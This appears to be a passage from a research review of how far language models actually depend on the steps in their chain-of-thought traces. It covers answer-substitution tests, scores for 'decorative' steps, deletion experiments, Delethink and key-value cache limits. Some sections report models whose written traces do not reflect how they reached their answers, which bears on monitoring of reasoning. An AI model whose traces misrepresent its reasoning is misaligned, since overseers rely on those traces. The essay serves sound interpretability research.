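Replacing the right answer in a trace is a harder test than adding false ones. Li, Shi and Li (2026) did this in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, using HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They replaced the right answer with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. Four Qwen3 models then gave that title as their answer in 27.5% to 41.8% of cases, even though they could also see the paragraphs with the right answer. In another test, two of these models scored within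 2.0 points of their full-trace results when given only the last line of the trace. Removing only that line lowered their scores by 2.9 to 8.5 points.

If a trace is cut before it states the answer, a model that reads it can't copy the answer directly. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided traces into ten parts and gave weaker models longer and longer openings. When these models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers on AIME came only once the opening contained the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% of their first correct answers came before the opening contained it.

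Copying doesn't explain all of the 94.5% either, because a trace usually states its answer when the derivation is complete, and a model that needed the whole derivation would also succeed at about that point. The 88.1% shows that models can often finish from a partial trace, although they could solve some of these problems without a trace. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that relies more on knowledge, 64.4% of first correct immediate answers came before the trace stated the answer, probably because the models knew or guessed it.

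A trace that is cut early can still contain the answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) measured where the right answer first appears in traces on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. For models trained on traces whose writer hadn't seen the answer, the right answer appeared in the first fifth of their traces about 36% of the time.

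Researchers could test sparse dependence directly by keeping only the steps that support a conclusion in the dependency graph, hiding the answer and the last result or two before it, and letting the model finish the calculation. Repeating the test with the same number of randomly chosen steps would show whether the graph had picked out the right ones.

### Decorative steps

The scores that Zhao and colleagues use to identify decorative steps come closer to measuring this. Each score combines two changes in the model's confidence when they alter the numbers in a step. *Necessity*, $N$, is the change when they leave the preceding steps intact, and *sufficiency*, $S$, is the change when they also alter the numbers in those steps.

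$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|N| + |S|\right).$$

Measuring sufficiency helps detect steps that have a backup. For example, s7 checks that "4 × 13 + 8 = 60". With the earlier steps intact, altering s7 might lower the model's confidence in 13 only from 99% to 98%, which gives a necessity of 0.01. With the earlier numbers altered, its confidence in 13 might be 60% if s7 is intact and 20% if s7 is altered too, which gives a sufficiency of 0.40. The score is then about 0.2, whereas s7 would have looked almost useless if only necessity had been tested.

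But s7 also contains the answer, 13. A step can get a high sufficiency score just because the model copies the answer from it, so the score doesn't fully separate steps that derive the answer from steps that only state it. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to score higher, which could be for either reason.

On MATH, decorative steps, which score 0.005 or less, make up nearly 60% of steps for Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Very influential steps are rare. In the traces of a distilled 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7.

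Most of the remaining steps in that model's traces have low scores too, so the share of decorative steps depends on the cut-off. Zhao and colleagues looked for a natural boundary by shifting a model's hidden states in a direction meant to make it use a step. They computed this direction by comparing influential steps with steps that scored zero. The shift had almost no effect when the steps chosen as influential scored below 0.03, which suggests that many steps above the 0.005 cut-off are decorative too.

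Zhao and colleagues then deleted steps and gave the model the shortened trace. For Nemotron3-Super-120B on MATH, deleting the lowest-scoring half preserved most of its accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps lowered it quickly. Deleting many steps together helps catch steps that score low only because another step repeats them. However, the lines that state the answer probably score high, so they would be removed only when the high-scoring steps are deleted. As the researchers describe the test, they didn't mask the answer, so the model copying it from the trace may explain part of the difference.

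A training experiment by Zhao and colleagues avoids the problem of the model copying its answer from a finished trace. They trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 traces with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed, then had it solve new problems from scratch. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its average trace shrank from 732 tokens to 488, so the shorter reasoning was enough for it to reach the answer. (They report the drop in length as 66%, but it is 33%.) The original model may still have used the steps the new one learned to leave out.

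### When the answer has other support

Deleting text can show that the remaining text is enough to produce the answer, but not that the deleted text had no effect. If the pens trace also contained the second derivation, 15 − 2 = 13, deleting either derivation alone might not change the answer, as with the repeated carries in Dalton's addition experiment.

The other support can also lie outside the trace, and Li, Shi and Li show how much a deletion test can then miss. They edited the evidence for a question so that it supported a different answer. They had a model write a trace from one version of the evidence, then answer with the other version in its context. In one set-up the model continued from its own reasoning, and in the other it received the trace in a new request, followed by the evidence.

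When the trace and the evidence agreed, removing the trace lowered GPT-OSS-20B's HotpotQA score by 4.7 points, both when the model was continuing its reasoning and when it was answering a new request. When they disagreed, the model followed the evidence 24% of the time when continuing its reasoning and 78% of the time in a new request. A deletion test would have shown no difference between the two set-ups, although the trace usually determined the answer in the first and the evidence usually did in the second.

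The model's own knowledge also supports its answers. GPT-OSS-120B answered 44% of GPQA questions correctly when forced to answer without a trace, compared with 71% with one. It would probably have answered many of these questions correctly whatever happened to the trace, so they reveal little about which parts of the trace it used. The AIME results are more informative because accuracy without a trace was between 0% and 4%. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) raised a similar objection to a measure from Lanham and colleagues that counts how often a model gives the same answer with and without its trace, because a model that can answer correctly without a trace will give the same answer both times.

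A model can even learn to write traces unrelated to its answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports on models trained on school maths problems paired with traces from unrelated problems. The models correctly answered 82% of problems like those in their training, but never wrote a valid trace. The paper cautions that they may have done useful reasoning internally. But a correct answer after a trace is not enough to show that the answer came from the steps in it.

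### Reasoning with only the recent text

Deleting parts of a finished trace tests what the model needs to give an answer, but testing what later steps need requires deleting earlier text while the model is still reasoning. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Markovian Thinker* with a method called *Delethink*. The model writes about 8,000 tokens as usual. A program then deletes everything except the question, the first 100 tokens of the trace and the most recent 4,000 or so. The model writes another 4,000 tokens, and the program repeats the deletion until the model finishes or reaches a limit.

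The main aim was to make training cheaper, but the method also works on models that haven't trained with it. For three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, each cell gives accuracy in per cent with the full trace available, then with Delethink:

| Model size | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.3, 37.2 | 23.6, 29.5 | 33.9, 34.6 | 19.2, 19.9 |
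| 7 billion | 54.4, 64.1 | 40.5, 47.1 | 50.7, 50.2 | 37.9, 39.7 |
| 14 billion | 68.9, 71.8 | 52.8, 52.5 | 55.6, 57.5 | 51.5, 52.2 |

Losing the older text did little harm. Delethink also let the models think past the 32,000 tokens at which the ordinary runs stopped, so its gains don't show that forgetting itself helps. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that a model is also less likely to stop when its context is short.

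The distilled models needed surprisingly little of their earlier text. With 8,000-token chunks, carrying over 1,000 tokens worked about as well as carrying over 7,000, but with 2,000-token chunks these models rarely finished. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a stronger model, did better on AIME and programming when more text was carried over. GPT-OSS-120B needed 16,000-token chunks to come close to its normal accuracy.

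Aghajohari and colleagues also looked for a task on which the method would fail, and chose crosswords, where the model has to keep track of every word it has already found. Accuracy was close to normal on 7 × 7 grids but fell on 14 × 14 ones. We would expect this pattern if the last steps depend on many earlier results that no longer fit in the carried text.

For most of the other tasks, later steps seem to need little text from more than a few thousand tokens back. Their premises may be nearby, or the model may restate old results often enough to keep a recent copy. It can also derive a lost result again from the question. This doesn't show that each step has only one or two premises, because at 25 tokens per sentence, 4,000 tokens hold 160 sentences, and a step could use any number of them. Traces shorter than the first chunk lose no text, so the GPQA results are less informative than those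 on AIME, where traces are much longer.

Other researchers restrict the model's *key-value cache*, the stored results of processing each earlier token, which attention reads from. Deleting entries saves memory, and the program can keep tokens that seem important, wherever they occur, instead of only the latest ones. *Back from the Future* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 90 AIME problems with a cache limited to 4,096 tokens, a quarter of what a 16,000-token trace would fill. The best method for choosing which tokens to keep scored 36.7% and the worst scored 14.4%, compared with 50.0%, apparently with the full cache. *Spend Bytes on Breadth* (2026) found gaps of 6.7 to 36.2 points between two ways of compressing the cache in long reasoning, so the choice of what to keep matters a lot.

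When a smaller cache lowers accuracy, it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from missing premises. The drop can overstate their effect because deleting entries often kept Qwen3-8B from finishing within the token limit, which counts as a wrong answer even if no step lacked a premise. It can also understate their effect, since the model computed the remaining entries while it could still attend to the deleted tokens, and those entries may hold some of the lost information. Delethink avoids this second problem by clearing the cache and processing the carried text again from scratch.
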